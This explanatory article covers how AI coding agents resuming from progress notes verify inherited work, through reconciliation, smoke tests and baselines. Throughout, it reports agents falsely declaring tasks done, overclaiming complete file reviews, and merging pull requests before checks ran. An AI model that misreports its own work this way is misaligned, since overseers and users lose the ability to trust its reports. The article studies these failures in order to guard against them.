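# Verification routines at session start for agents resuming from written progress notes

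## What a resuming agent inherits and how it can be wrong

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop. It reads files, runs commands, edits code or sends requests to other services, then uses the results to choose the next step. Long tasks are usually split into sessions, each of which starts with no memory of earlier ones apart from what it is given at the start or finds in files. The harness is the software and prompts around the model that start sessions, supply tools and decide when work stops. Before a session ends, the agent often writes progress notes for the next one, covering what it did, what failed and what comes next. A verification routine at session start is a set of checks that the new session (the successor) runs on the material its predecessor left, before building on it. These checks exist because an agent wrote the notes, usually without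 anyone reviewing them, and because files, services and accounts can change after the notes are written.

### Why long tasks run in sessions

The most familiar reason is the context window, which is all the text a model can refer to while generating a response. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* compares it to working memory. Every file the agent opens and every command output takes up space in the window. According to Dettmers (2026) in *CliffCompaction*, complex agent tasks need millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), more than even a million-token window holds.

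An agent's work can deteriorate well before its context window is full. In a March 2026 article on harness design, Anthropic describes models that lose coherence as the window fills. Some also show "context anxiety", wrapping up early as they near what they treat as its limit. Developers have two main remedies. Compaction summarises the earlier part of the conversation in place, so the same agent continues with a shorter history. A context reset clears the window and starts a fresh agent with a structured handoff that gives the state of the work and the next steps.

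Compaction and resets both lose information. Prabaker and Wilson (2026) warn in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* that compaction summaries are lossy and can drift. To keep such drift from building up, Dettmers proposes a technique that only cuts or drops old content and never rewords it. The loss is more abrupt after a reset. The successor has the handoff and the files, and must work out again whatever the predecessor knew but did not write down.

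Whether a harness needs resets depends partly on the model. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed context anxiety so strongly that compaction alone did not suffice. Opus 4.5 largely stopped showing it, so the company dropped resets from that harness and ran the whole build as one continuous session with compaction. Agents may still need to resume from notes as models improve, because several causes of a break are unrelated to how well a model handles a full context window. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that in the first version of the company's hosted agent service, the session was lost if its container (the isolated environment that held the agent and its files) failed. The company has since moved the event log outside the container, so a restarted harness can continue from the last event. Time on a shared computing cluster can also run out mid-session, which is one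 reason Anthropic's *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026) advises agents to save their work often. The same article mentions a C compiler that Claude built over roughly 2,000 sessions.

Some agents are designed to resume routinely from stored information. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that sleep most of the time, wake when a scheduled task or an outside event calls for work, save information about what happened and go back to sleep.

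### The files in Anthropic's harness of November 2025

*Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, describes a concrete design for handoffs between sessions that grew out of two failures. Anthropic had run Opus 4.5 in a loop across many context windows with a short request, such as one for a clone of its chat site, claude.ai. Often the agent tried to build too much at once and ran out of context in the middle of a feature. The next session then found the feature half-built and undocumented, had to guess what had happened, and spent much of its time getting the basic application to work again. This happened even with compaction, which did not always pass on clear instructions. The second failure came later in a project, when a new session saw that some features had already been built and declared the job done.

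In the design that followed, the first session gets a prompt of its own and does no ordinary feature work. It acts as an initializer and leaves four things behind:

- `init.sh`, a script that sets up and starts the application;
- `claude-progress.txt`, a running log of what the agents have done;
- a feature list, which turns the short request into a structured file of required behaviours;
- a first commit in git, the version-control system that stores each saved state of the code along with a message about it.

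For the claude.ai clone, the feature list had more than 200 entries, and the initializer marked all of them as failing. One entry, in the category "functional", requires the New Chat button to open a fresh conversation. Its five test steps are to open the main interface, click the button, and confirm that a new conversation exists, that the chat area shows its welcome state, and that the conversation appears in the sidebar. The last field reads `"passes": false`. The file is in JSON, a strict format for structured data. JSON does not prevent bad edits, but the team chose it because, as Prabaker and Wilson explain, their models were less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary formatted text.

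In each later session, the agent reads the log, runs the script and a smoke test (a short check that the system starts and its most basic functions respond), and chooses one failing feature. It builds that feature, tests it in a browser, commits the code and marks the feature as passing. If any features are still marked as failing, another fresh session begins.

A list of this kind helps with premature declarations of victory, since a session that stops early leaves dozens of entries still marked as failing. It helps less with the reliability of what the successor reads, because an agent changes each mark from false to true and writes the log and commit messages. Each of these is a completion claim, a statement that a piece of work is done, and can be wrong. A requirement that the initializer missed also never appears as failing, and Wilson concedes that the long early lists could force later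 sessions to carry out mistaken design decisions.

### Five kinds of wrong inheritance

The state a successor inherits includes notes, code, git history and the environment the predecessor worked in. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had agents continue work that other agents had submitted, and they inherited installed software, a compiled application and running virtual machines. The inherited state also includes effects the predecessor has already caused elsewhere, such as a payment or a sent message. It can mislead a successor through false completion, omission, staleness, a broken environment, or unknown effects outside the files.

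*False completion* means that the inherited record marks unfinished work as done. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done." It was supposed to update a pull request (a proposal to merge changes into a project), but that pull request tracked a different branch, in the contributor's own copy of the repository, and so did not receive the changes. A successor with only that report would have no reason to check the pull request again. Li and colleagues also describe an acceptance bias in successors, which tend to let inherited work, rather than the original request, define what remains to be done.

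Notes suffer from *omission* when they lack something necessary, even if everything in them is true. In its article on scientific computing, Anthropic considers failed approaches the most important thing to write down. Its sample entry records that one numerical solver could not handle a stiff system of equations and that the agent switched to another. Without that entry, the next session may well try the first solver again. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured the effect of missing context. They interrupted a coding agent at 181 points across 75 programming tasks, froze the code, and let a successor take over with or without information about the earlier work. With the code alone, a successor using the model Qwen needed a median of 99 events (model actions and tool results) to finish; with structured notes it needed 55. The share of solved tasks rose only from 46.4% to 50.8%,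 a difference that was not statistically significant, so for that model omission mostly caused repeated work. At 61 of the 181 points the code already solved the task, but a successor without a record of what its predecessor had tested could not know this until it ran the tests itself.

*Stale* statements were correct when the agent wrote them but no longer are. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) describes two cases. After the software company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, a library for web interfaces, a guidance file for agents still described the dashboard as a React 18 project for 13 days. In the repository of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, an instruction file contained, for 24 days, an instruction to update a document that no longer existed. These files held standing instructions, but progress notes go stale in the same way whenever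 a person or another agent changes the project between sessions.

Information can also go stale during a session. In a constructed example from *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026), an agent reads in a file that a shop offers free shipping on orders of 100 or more. The file is correct at the time, but the threshold then drops to 50 without the agent seeing the change, and the agent answers that an order of 60 does not qualify. A check at session start can therefore catch only information that went stale before the check ran.

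A *broken environment* is one in which the system itself does not work, whether or not the notes are accurate. Half-built features broke the environment in Anthropic's experiment, and the successor could not begin the next feature until the application ran again. At 10 of KC and Budathoki's 181 interruption points, the code failed tests that had passed before the predecessor's edits. That share is modest, but they chose the points by events such as the first edit or the first test result, whereas a crash or an exhausted context window can interrupt work at any point.

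*Unknown effects outside the files* are the hardest kind to find by reading. In *Do Not Restart*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that must pay an invoice and send the receipt. The payment succeeds, but control passes to another model before the receipt is sent. A successor that starts over pays twice, and one that sees the payment and declares success never sends the receipt. The saved state may not reveal such an error. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) tested version 1.15.2 of CrewAI, a framework for building agent workflows, and found that resuming from a checkpoint repeated a finished step, yet the final counter in the saved state matched that of a correct run. If the step had charged a card, the customer would have paid twice, and only the outside account would have shown the second charge.

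Better record-keeping reduces this gap but does not close it. *Nexus* (2026) reproduces the worst case by stopping the agent's process after an outside service has committed an operation but before the agent has recorded it. A journal cannot show afterwards whether an unrecorded operation took effect, so someone has to ask the service. A mistake here can also be permanent. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that payments, messages and deletions often have no literal undo, and only 27 of the 435 works it examined had any mechanism for rolling back an agent's actions.

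### How often agents declare success falsely

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) reports rates on two benchmarks of what Advani calls false success, in which the agent claims to have completed the task but a programmatic check of the resulting state shows that it has not. The larger dataset comes from tau2-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. The agent talks to a simulated customer and acts on a database, and the benchmark then compares the end state with what the task required. Advani collected 9,876 runs from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Of these, 1,730 failed.

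Advani sorted the failures by the agent's closing message, using text patterns that matched claims of completion or admissions of failure. The patterns agreed with human labels 91.5% of the time in a sample of 200. Of the failures, 616 (35.6%) were false successes, 753 (43.5%) were honest failures, and 361 fitted neither description clearly. False successes ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. They made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the state independently. Advani offers independent checking as a hypothesis for the lower telecom share, since the evidence comes from a single domain with 15 false successes.

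These figures are shares of failures, but a successor that finds an entry marked "done" needs to know how many such claims are false. If all 8,146 successful runs also ended in a claim of success, about 7% of the claims in the whole set were false, and about 12% of those in the airline and retail tasks. At 7%, about 14 of the 200 passing marks in a feature list would be wrong. That is only an illustration, because a service call is much shorter than a software project and nobody wrote those closing messages for another session to build on.

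The second benchmark, AppWorld, has coding agents operate simulated apps such as email, payments and music. The agent ends by writing "success" or "fail" into a database field, so its report needs no interpretation. Advani kept only the two agent designs that sometimes wrote "fail", since the others reported success every time they finished. Of the 1,879 failed runs with an explicit status, 1,425 (75.8%) were marked "success". The share was highest on the easiest tasks (88.2%) and lowest on the hardest (70.1%). The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder, all long superseded, so the figure is useful evidence that the pattern extends to coding agents but a weaker guide to present rates.

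Newer models still have this problem. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, file-review tasks that fitted into their context windows. They then checked the tool records to see which files each agent had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent read no distinctive line of at least one file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, it claimed a full review or did not mention the gap.

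## Comparing the notes with the actual state of the work

A false completion claim can read like a true one, so the successor has to look at the work itself. Reconciliation means comparing each statement in the notes with the files, processes or accounts it describes before starting anything new. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a long review of research and practitioner reports, makes it the first step of every resumed run. Practitioners describe failures this check would have caught, and several experiments measure how successors cope with inherited notes and files. Very little of this evidence isolates the effect of the check.

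### The procedure

The successor first reads the notes as a list of claims. When it reads "the login form is finished and its tests pass", it learns only where to look and what its predecessor concluded. An agent writes such a line from whatever is in its context at the time, which, as Jarmak points out, may include old tool output, checklists and summaries of earlier attempts. Amolith's *resuming-work-through-lunatask*, a set of instructions for coding agents, calls handoff notes "navigation aids". The agent must read the current source even where the notes quote code, because the quoted lines may have changed.

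Next, the successor inspects the project, using Git for most of the information it needs. `git status` shows the current branch and any uncommitted edits in the working tree (the files on disk), `git log` lists recent commits, and `git diff` shows what changed between two saved states. The successor also needs to know which commit its predecessor started from, because the working tree can be clean whether the predecessor committed its work or did nothing. The branch will have moved past the starting commit only if work was committed. If someone else has moved the branch in the meantime, the successor has to resolve the difference before it relies on the task list. Git doesn't track running processes, so the successor lists those separately. A server left over from the last session may still occupy a port or run code from before the latest edits.

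The successor then checks each claim against something it can observe. Under Jarmak's rule, the observation should come from the authoritative system for that fact, so another summary of the predecessor's report does not count.

| Claim in the notes | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| A feature is in place | The diff since the starting commit contains it, and the relevant tests pass in this workspace |
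| The database has its new structure | The migration file exists, the database has the new schema, and a test on an isolated copy works |
| A cloud setting has changed | The provider's control system returns the new value |
| A report's figures are correct | The source records and the calculation produce the same figures |
| A pull request is open | The code host returns a request with the expected commit |

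The successor can then mark each claim as confirmed if it agrees with the observation, contradicted if the observation rules it out, and unknown otherwise, including when the successor could not check it. Keeping "unknown" separate stops the successor from guessing. A wrong guess about an unrecorded payment can mean paying the supplier twice or not at all.

The last step is to decide whether to continue, repair or restart. Jarmak describes a small automated version of this decision. In one of Jarmak's systems, a controller program had given several agents the wrong starting commit, and a guard blocked one of them only after others had begun work. The repaired guard inspects the repository and chooses one of three actions. If the workspace is on the expected commit, the guard lets the run proceed. If the workspace is on the wrong branch and contains nothing worth keeping, the guard rebuilds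 it from the right commit. If the workspace contains work that the system cannot safely move, the guard stops the run with a visible error.

Practitioners differ on how much of this an agent should decide alone. If the code differs significantly from the notes, Amolith wants the agent to stop, summarise the differences and wait, because the user may know why things changed. That works when the user is present, but an unattended overnight run could stall as soon as a colleague commits a change. The guard's division seems the better default for such runs, because the agent stops only when continuing could destroy something.

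### A nearly complete checklist and an empty branch

*My AI Agent Said It Was Done. It Hadn't Done Anything* (2026), a post on the blog Push to Prod, describes what can happen without this comparison. The author runs coding agents with a tool called GZA, which gives each task its own git worktree, a separate working directory attached to the same repository. To keep half-finished code off the branch, agents were instructed in the prompt not to commit anything until the tests passed. One agent completed most of its to-do list, then reached its turn limit and failed. It had not written the tests yet, so it had committed nothing, and its work was lost when GZA deleted the worktree, as it did whenever a task ended.

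The author then resumed the task. The new run received a clean worktree and a to-do list with most steps ticked. It deferred step 7 for reasons the author could not fully determine, ticked step 8, and reported success after seven turns. The author discovered that the branch was empty only when running a code review.

The ticked list and the clean worktree were both consistent with the work being nearly done. Jarmak observes that their agreement adds no independent evidence, because every clue came from the same failed attempt. Comparing the branch with its starting commit would have exposed the problem, since the two were identical.

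The author made four changes:

- When a task fails, GZA commits whatever exists, and skips the hooks (automatic checks that could reject the commit).
- The resume prompt tells the agent to compare the to-do list with the branch before it continues.
- Worktrees stay on disk after a task ends, so that the author can examine them.
- Each resumption gets a new task ID, because the resumed run had overwritten the logs, times and turn counts of the original.

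Only the new resume prompt is a check at session start. With that prompt alone, the agent would have found nothing on the branch and repeated the work, which Jarmak considers far better than falsely reporting success. The commit on failure is what saves the work itself. Because a partial commit can also preserve insecure code or edits that never passed a test, Jarmak recommends keeping such work in a private reference or a retained worktree until someone has reviewed it. The post covers one incident and gives no later measurements, so it doesn't show how reliably agents follow the new instruction.

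### What a record of earlier work is worth

The best measurements of how notes affect a successor come from KC and Budathoki, who interrupted work on 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues with tests that decide whether a solution works. The tasks take a person between 15 minutes and four hours, according to the benchmark's ratings. A Qwen model began each task and was interrupted at up to three points: after its first edit to the source code, after the first test or build result that followed, and after its first edit in response to a failed check. All 75 tasks reached the first two points, but only 31 reached the third, for a total of 181 handoff points.

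At each point, the successor received the original task and the same frozen repository, with one of four views of the earlier work. The first view was the repository alone. The second added the raw trace, a log of the predecessor's commands, edits and results. The third added free-form summary notes, and the fourth added structured notes. In the structured notes, the experiment's software filled in facts such as the changed files and the last test command, while the predecessor's model wrote fields such as remaining uncertainty and the recommended next action. Each of three models took over from every point under every view, for a total of 2,172 runs.

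| Successor | View | Tasks solved | Median events | Median prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Repository only | 46.4% | 99 | 1.63 million |
| | Raw trace | 52.5% | 41 | 811,000 |
| | Summary notes | 51.4% | 53 | 602,000 |
| | Structured notes | 50.8% | 55 | 660,000 |
| Gemma | Repository only | 42.5% | 49 | 738,000 |
| | Raw trace | 49.2% | 21 | 300,000 |
| | Summary notes | 44.2% | 33 | 319,000 |
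| | Structured notes | 43.6% | 39 | 317,000 |
| Devstral | Repository only | 34.3% | 175 | 3.94 million |
| | Raw trace | 49.2% | 73 | 1.66 million |
| | Summary notes | 43.6% | 123 | 2.30 million |
| | Structured notes | 44.8% | 125 | 2.30 million |

Every kind of record saved effort, cutting median events by 20 to 59% and prompt tokens by 42 to 63%. The reduction in events persisted when KC and Budathoki repeated 40 of the Qwen takeovers three times each, and raw traces reduced events in all nine pairings when each of the three models served as predecessor. These counts exclude the effort of writing the notes.

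Gains in solved tasks were smaller and less consistent. Raw traces helped all three successors solve more tasks, by 6.1 to 14.9 percentage points. Notes helped Devstral by about 10 points, but the gains for Qwen and Gemma, between 1.1 and 5.0 points, were not statistically significant. Raw traces had the best overall results in the table, but they made the median first prompt 87,000 characters long, compared with about 10,000 with notes. A log of a session that lasted many hours would be far longer.

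Records also helped Devstral avoid breaking finished work. At the 61 points where the code already solved the task, it ended with a working solution 77.0% of the time when it had only the repository, and at least 93.4% of the time when it also had a trace or notes.

Notes could also mislead. At the 110 points where the task was unfinished and earlier behaviour still worked, Gemma solved slightly fewer tasks with notes (15.5% and 16.4%) than without them (17.3%). In one task from pytest, a testing tool, the structured notes did not make clear whether the predecessor's change had passed its tests. The Qwen successor failed with these notes but succeeded with either the raw trace or the free-form summary. In a task from Sphinx, a documentation tool, however, only the structured notes led to a solution. They identified the bug, the relevant test and the doubt about the partial fix.

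All the successors, including those with only the repository, had the same standing instruction to treat handoff details as "historical notes from the previous agent, not ground truth", take the requirements from the original task, and verify important claims against the repository before relying on them. The experiment therefore measures how much notes help a successor that has been told to check them. It can't show how much the checking helps, because no successor ran without the instruction. Even with it, KC and Budathoki found that some successors trusted the predecessor's interpretation too much and continued down an unproductive path.

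### When a restart beats continuing

How much history to pass on depends partly on which model wrote it. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) switched models partway through each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They used two pairs, each with a cheaper, weaker model and a stronger one: Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol. The model taking over always inherited the edited files, along with the full transcript, a summary, or only a short message that a previous agent had worked on the task.

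Their main measure is the share of the quality gap between the two models that a handoff recovers:

recovery = (handoff's success rate − weaker model's rate) ÷ (stronger model's rate − weaker model's rate)

If the weaker model alone solves 60% of tasks, the stronger one 80% and the handoff 70%, recovery is 50%.

| Direction | History passed on | Claude pair | GPT pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker to stronger | Full transcript | 47% | 36% |
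| | Predecessor's summary | 60% | 40% |
| | None, files only | 64% | 84% |
| Stronger to weaker | Full transcript | 50% | 79% |
| | Predecessor's summary | 56% | 72% |
| | None, files only | 28% | 53% |

A stronger successor did better without the weaker model's transcript, perhaps because the transcript anchored it to the earlier model's mistakes, while a weaker successor did much worse without the stronger model's history. This may help explain why raw traces worked so well for KC and Budathoki, whose predecessor was never much weaker than its successors. Devstral, which solved the fewest tasks from the repository alone, gained the most from Qwen's trace. The two studies used different models and agent software, so the comparison is loose.

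In the same results, restarting had a higher solve rate than continuing from the transcript for both model pairs. When Opus continued from Haiku's full transcript, it solved 69.2% of tasks at an average cost of $1.61. Discarding Haiku's transcript and edits and giving Opus the original task would have solved 79.2% for $0.90, including the money already spent on Haiku. For the GPT pair, restarting cost more than continuing ($0.51 against $0.36) but solved 83.7% of tasks instead of 67.5%.

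Restarting even beat continuing from the predecessor's files without its transcript, by 6.8 points for Claude and 4.0 for GPT, at a slightly higher cost. This suggests that a predecessor's edits can hold back a stronger successor even when it doesn't see the predecessor's reasoning. Ganz and colleagues calculated the restart figures from separate complete runs. The handoff prompts also didn't tell successors to check the inherited work, and a successor that checked it first might narrow the gap. The tasks were short, with Opus needing only 31 steps on average to finish one alone, so a restart discarded little work. In a project with 200 finished features, the same evidence would support restarting the one doubtful feature and keeping the rest.

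### When notes expire

Some projects limit how long an agent may rely on a handoff note. gzkit's *Agent Session Handoff Obligations*, one software project's rules for its coding agents, set these limits:

| Age of the note | What the successor must do |
|---|---|
| Under 24 hours | Resume directly |
| 24 to 72 hours | Resume with caution and mention the elapsed time |
| 72 hours to 7 days | Get a person to verify the note first |
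| Over 7 days | Get a person to verify it, and consider writing a new one |

New commits, changed files or a diverging branch can move a note into a staler class regardless of its age. On resuming, the agent finds the newest note, classifies it, waits for a person if the class requires it, loads the earlier notes in the chain and starts on the first next step.

gzkit gives no data behind the thresholds, and age is only a rough guide. A note can become wrong within minutes if a colleague pushes a commit, while a two-week-old note about an untouched repository may still describe the code perfectly. If the note records the commit it describes, one git command shows what has changed since. Age is more useful for things that the repository does not record, such as expiring credentials, supplier prices and the state of remote services.

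A successor that detects a change still has to respond correctly, and *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often fail to. An agent worked on a coding task until a scheduled point, where the test software saved its history and workspace. The agent then continued from that saved state twice, first with nothing changed and then after a relevant change that it could discover and recover from. In the second run, the agent relied on a history that predated the change, much like a successor with stale notes. The benchmark has 120 scenarios in 12 families of change, each with nine scheduled points.

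All 17 systems did worse after a change. GPT-6 Astra, the best of them, succeeded in 67.35% of the unchanged continuations and 24.79% of the changed ones. When it succeeded without the change, it also succeeded in the matching changed continuation less than a third of the time.

Agents' success depended heavily on the kind of change. Huang and colleagues scored each kind mainly by how often an agent succeeded both with and without the change. Agents did best with edits to the code, with Kimi-K3 reaching 63.50% when a user had edited the implementation. When a process, port, lock or cache had changed, 16 of the 17 systems scored zero. All 17 scored zero when the tools or session rules had changed, and also when evidence from an earlier state was out of date. These results are a reason to put running processes and tool access on the inspection list, because an agent that reads only the git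 history will not see them.

A follow-up experiment with five open-weight systems comes closest to a direct test of reconciliation. The agents were first told that something had changed, then also given a read-only refresh of the current state, and finally also had the dialogue from before the change removed from their context. Together these steps raised the success rate by 5.98 to 8.71 percentage points, and removing the old dialogue brought the largest gain in four of the five systems. This is encouraging for session-start checks, because an agent that reads the current state in a new session is in a similar position, with no old dialogue in its context. Even so, final success rates were only 10.89 to 17.54%. Beyond four million tokens per continuation, quadrupling the budget again added at most 0.28 points.

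### Effects outside the repository

For payments, messages and orders, the successor has to look beyond the files. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026), published on the software engineer Martin Fowler's site, gives the example of an agent that keeps a manufacturer's parts in stock. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager's approval, places an order and waits three more weeks for the goods. In that time its process may restart, and messages may arrive late, twice or not at all. With durable execution, the runtime (the software that runs the program) records the result of every step that interacts with the outside world. After a crash, the program runs again, skips the steps with recorded results and uses those results to rebuild its state.

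The record can still miss the most recent step, as in the crash that *Nexus* reproduces. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe a "window of vulnerability" between the service's action and the caller's recording of the result. Writing the record before acting doesn't solve the problem, because the record may then describe an action that never happened. Loop & Retry's *The timeout that might have worked* (2026) concludes that a timeout is an unknown outcome and recommends checking whether the request took effect before sending it again.

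The UT Austin slides describe a case where a request to create a pull request times out. The agent has included a marker in the request's text, identifying the task and the commit. On restart, it searches the code host for that marker. If it finds nothing, it creates the pull request. If it finds a pull request with the expected commit and target branch, it adopts that one. If either differs, it should stop, because something unexpected has happened. Searching by title would be unsafe, since a person's draft or an abandoned attempt could have the same title. The restarted agent should also search before it edits anything, because the marker includes the commit, and new commits would lead it to search for a marker that was never used.

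Jarmak notes that an old worker's request may still be travelling through the network after a replacement has taken over, so its effect can appear after the replacement has searched for it and found nothing. If the replacement then repeats the request, an idempotency key protects against duplicating the action. The key is a unique string that the agent sends with a request. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the first result without repeating the action. The payment company Stripe accepts such keys for card charges.

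The key has to identify the intended operation. If each attempt generates its own key, the service treats the retry as new work, and if the key identifies only the customer, the service could merge two legitimate orders. A resuming agent can reuse the right key only if the previous agent saved it before making the call, or if both can derive it from the task.

Keys can also expire. AWS recommends this to keep the store small while maintaining the guarantee within the expected retry window. That suits a program that retries after seconds, but if a session resumes weeks later, the service may no longer recognise the key and may treat the request as new. The successor then has to look up the effect itself. It can use a locally stored receipt to work out where to look, but the UT Austin slides rank the receipt below the service's own state.

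When a service offers neither a usable lookup nor a key, Jarmak has the workflow stop and ask a person to establish what happened. In a demonstration, Jarmak killed a simple workflow after it requested a merge but before it recorded the result. On restart, it requested the merge again and reported success. A guarded version, killed at the same point, requested the merge only once, alerted a person and marked the run as failed. The guarded run is more reliable, even though it was marked as failed, because whoever reads the record next can see that the outcome was uncertain.

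### When the notes match and the work is wrong

A file can exist and match the notes but still be wrong. In the study by KC and Budathoki, all 181 handoff points came after the predecessor had edited source code, so a note such as "changed the input-handling module" would have matched the repository every time. The code solved the task at only 61 of those points. Automatic validation of notes has the same limit. gzkit rejects a handoff document that refers to a missing file, but that rule cannot detect a bug in a file that exists. Jarmak would have the verifier check a claim that a service rejects invalid input by sending some and watching for the rejection.

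Comparing the notes with the work checks only what the notes mention. If no predecessor wrote a requirement down, the successor has no claim to check, and the acceptance bias that Li and colleagues describe makes it less likely to look further. A damaged checkpoint can also mislead the successor if it compares the notes only with that checkpoint.

A progress note can report test results accurately even when work has been lost. In one *SWE-Shift* scenario, a collaborator added a function to Django, a web framework, while an agent was fixing an issue there. The agent first used the new function, then removed it while completing the fix. All 39 original tests passed. A progress note reporting that result would have been correct, and a successor that reran the tests would have confirmed it, even though the collaborator's function was gone.

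## Rerunning smoke tests and end-to-end checks before new work

Comparing the notes with the files can show that a feature's code exists, but the successor has to run the feature to learn whether it works. Many harnesses therefore have each new session start the application and try a few finished features before adding anything. This check is good at catching an application that no longer runs, but much worse at catching a few isolated faults among many working features.

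### The routine in Anthropic's quickstart

Anthropic published its November 2025 harness together with a quickstart, a sample program that developers can run and adapt. Every session after the first receives the same prompt, which a Japanese tutorial on the programming site Qiita, *【実装編】長時間稼働AIエージェントをPythonで作る*, reproduces in English. The session begins as follows:

1. The agent runs `pwd` to find its working directory, lists the files and reads the application's specification.
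2. It reads the first 50 lines of the feature list, the progress notes and the last 20 commit messages, then counts the features still marked as failing.
3. It runs `init.sh` to start the application.
4. It tests one or two of the passing features that are "most core to the app's functionality".
5. If it finds a problem, it immediately changes that feature's mark back to failing and adds the problem to a list.
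6. It repairs everything on the list, and only then chooses a new feature.

The agent tests the application through its real interface. For the claude.ai clone, Anthropic had the agent use Puppeteer, a browser automation tool, to start a new chat, send a message and wait for the reply. This short test covers most of the application, because the page has to load, the server has to receive the message and get an answer, and the answer has to appear on the screen. Anthropic thinks that if the agent had skipped the check and started a new feature on a broken application, it would probably have made the damage worse.

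The prompt defines problems broadly enough to include white text on a white background, wrong timestamps and buttons too close together, so a session may spend most of its time on cosmetic repairs. That suits an application that one agent is building alone. walkinglabs' *AGENTS.md*, an instruction file for long-running coding projects, has a narrower rule that the agent must fix a basic smoke or end-to-end check that is already failing before it starts a new feature.

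Other developers have changed the routine. *YOUR ROLE* (Swanson, 2026), a third-party prompt template adapted from Anthropic's quickstart, keeps the steps above and adds a long checklist for detecting fake data and a tool that returns up to three random passing features. The software developer Simon Willison simply starts any session on an existing project by telling the agent to run the tests. The agent then has to work out how to run them, which Willison says makes it almost certain to run them again after its own changes. The habit can therefore be useful even when the previous session left nothing broken.

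None of these developers reports a controlled measurement of the routine's effect. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025), a summary of Anthropic's article, notes that the article gives no bug rates, cost per feature or comparison with a baseline. Anthropic does report that browser tools improved results dramatically, but it does not separate the effect of the check at the start from that of the other testing an agent does during a session.

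### What each level of testing can reveal

A chat application shows how much depends on the kind of test.

| Check | What it runs | What a pass supports | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | The tools that turn source code into a program | The code is complete enough to compile | The send button does nothing |
| Unit tests | Single functions with prepared inputs | The function that formats a message returns the right text | The page never calls that function |
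| Smoke test | The started system and its most basic functions | The server starts and the main page loads | Sending a message fails |
| End-to-end check | The whole system, through the browser | A user can send a message and see a reply | Anything the check did not try |

Anthropic found that, without explicit instructions, Claude tended to stop after running unit tests or sending requests straight to the server with the command-line tool `curl`, and sometimes failed to notice that the feature did not work for a user. Once it had a browser, it found bugs that were not apparent from the code.

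Faults that pass the quicker tests can also do the most harm. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025) describes three ways automated changes to thousands of software components go wrong. An agent that produces no pull request is a minor annoyance, and one whose pull request fails the automated checks is frustrating. Spotify considers a change that passes those checks but works incorrectly the most serious, because reviewers find it hard to spot. An agent that resumes the work and only reruns the same checks will miss the fault too.

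A large test suite can still miss an application's most important behavior. *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes an agent's project that had 154 tests and no coverage of the application's core flow. Meiklejohn also noticed that the agent was merging pull requests before their checks had begun, which the repository's rules allowed because no check existed yet to block the merge. Similarly, a test run that executes no tests has no failures, so an agent resuming the work should record how many tests ran.

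A passing mark in a feature list could come from any of these levels. *YOLO MODE* (2026), a second template in Swanson's repository, is for quick prototypes and skips all browser tests. The agent marks a feature as passing once the code gets through a linter, which looks for suspicious patterns, and a type checker, which looks for values of the wrong kind. Neither tool runs the application. If a project moves from this mode to a stricter one, the new session should treat all old marks as unverified.

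### Why the first results need recording

Test results from before a session's first edit serve as its baseline. The agent can compare later results with them, one test at a time:

| Before the first edit | After the edits | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | The tested behaviour still works |
| Pass | Fail | The session's own edits broke it |
| Fail | Fail | The session inherited the failure |
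| Fail | Pass | The session repaired it |

An agent without a baseline has only the test results from after its changes. It may search its own edits for a bug that was already there, or dismiss a bug it just caused as an old one. walkinglabs similarly advises testing first because new work can hide a broken starting state.

A useful baseline records the commit, the command, the number of tests that ran and the name of each failing test. A count of failures is not enough, because it stays the same if the session repairs one feature and breaks another. An agent that forgot to record a baseline can often rebuild one by checking out the starting commit in a separate worktree and running the tests there. This restores only the code, and a database or an outside service may have changed in the meantime.

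Once a comparison shows a new failure, the agent has to find the change that caused it. The *Autonomous Coding Agent Demo*, a third-party extension of Anthropic's quickstart, uses `git blame`, which shows the commit that last changed each line. The result is only a clue, because an error often appears far from the edit that caused it. `git bisect` is slower but more dependable. It tests a commit halfway between the last good state and the first known bad one, then repeats this on the half that must contain the fault. Searching 20 commits takes at most five test runs.

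A baseline also helps when fixing every failure first is impractical. In a large shared codebase, some tests may have been failing for months because another team has to decide what the correct behaviour is. An agent that insisted on fixing them would never reach its own task. The agent can instead leave the known failures alone and make sure its session adds no new ones.

### The chance of finding a broken feature

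Suppose that N features are marked as passing, b of them are actually broken, and the session rechecks k features chosen at random. There are C(N, k) ways to choose k features from N, and C(N − b, k) of those choices avoid every broken one. The chance of drawing at least one broken feature is therefore:

P = 1 − C(N − b, k) / C(N, k)

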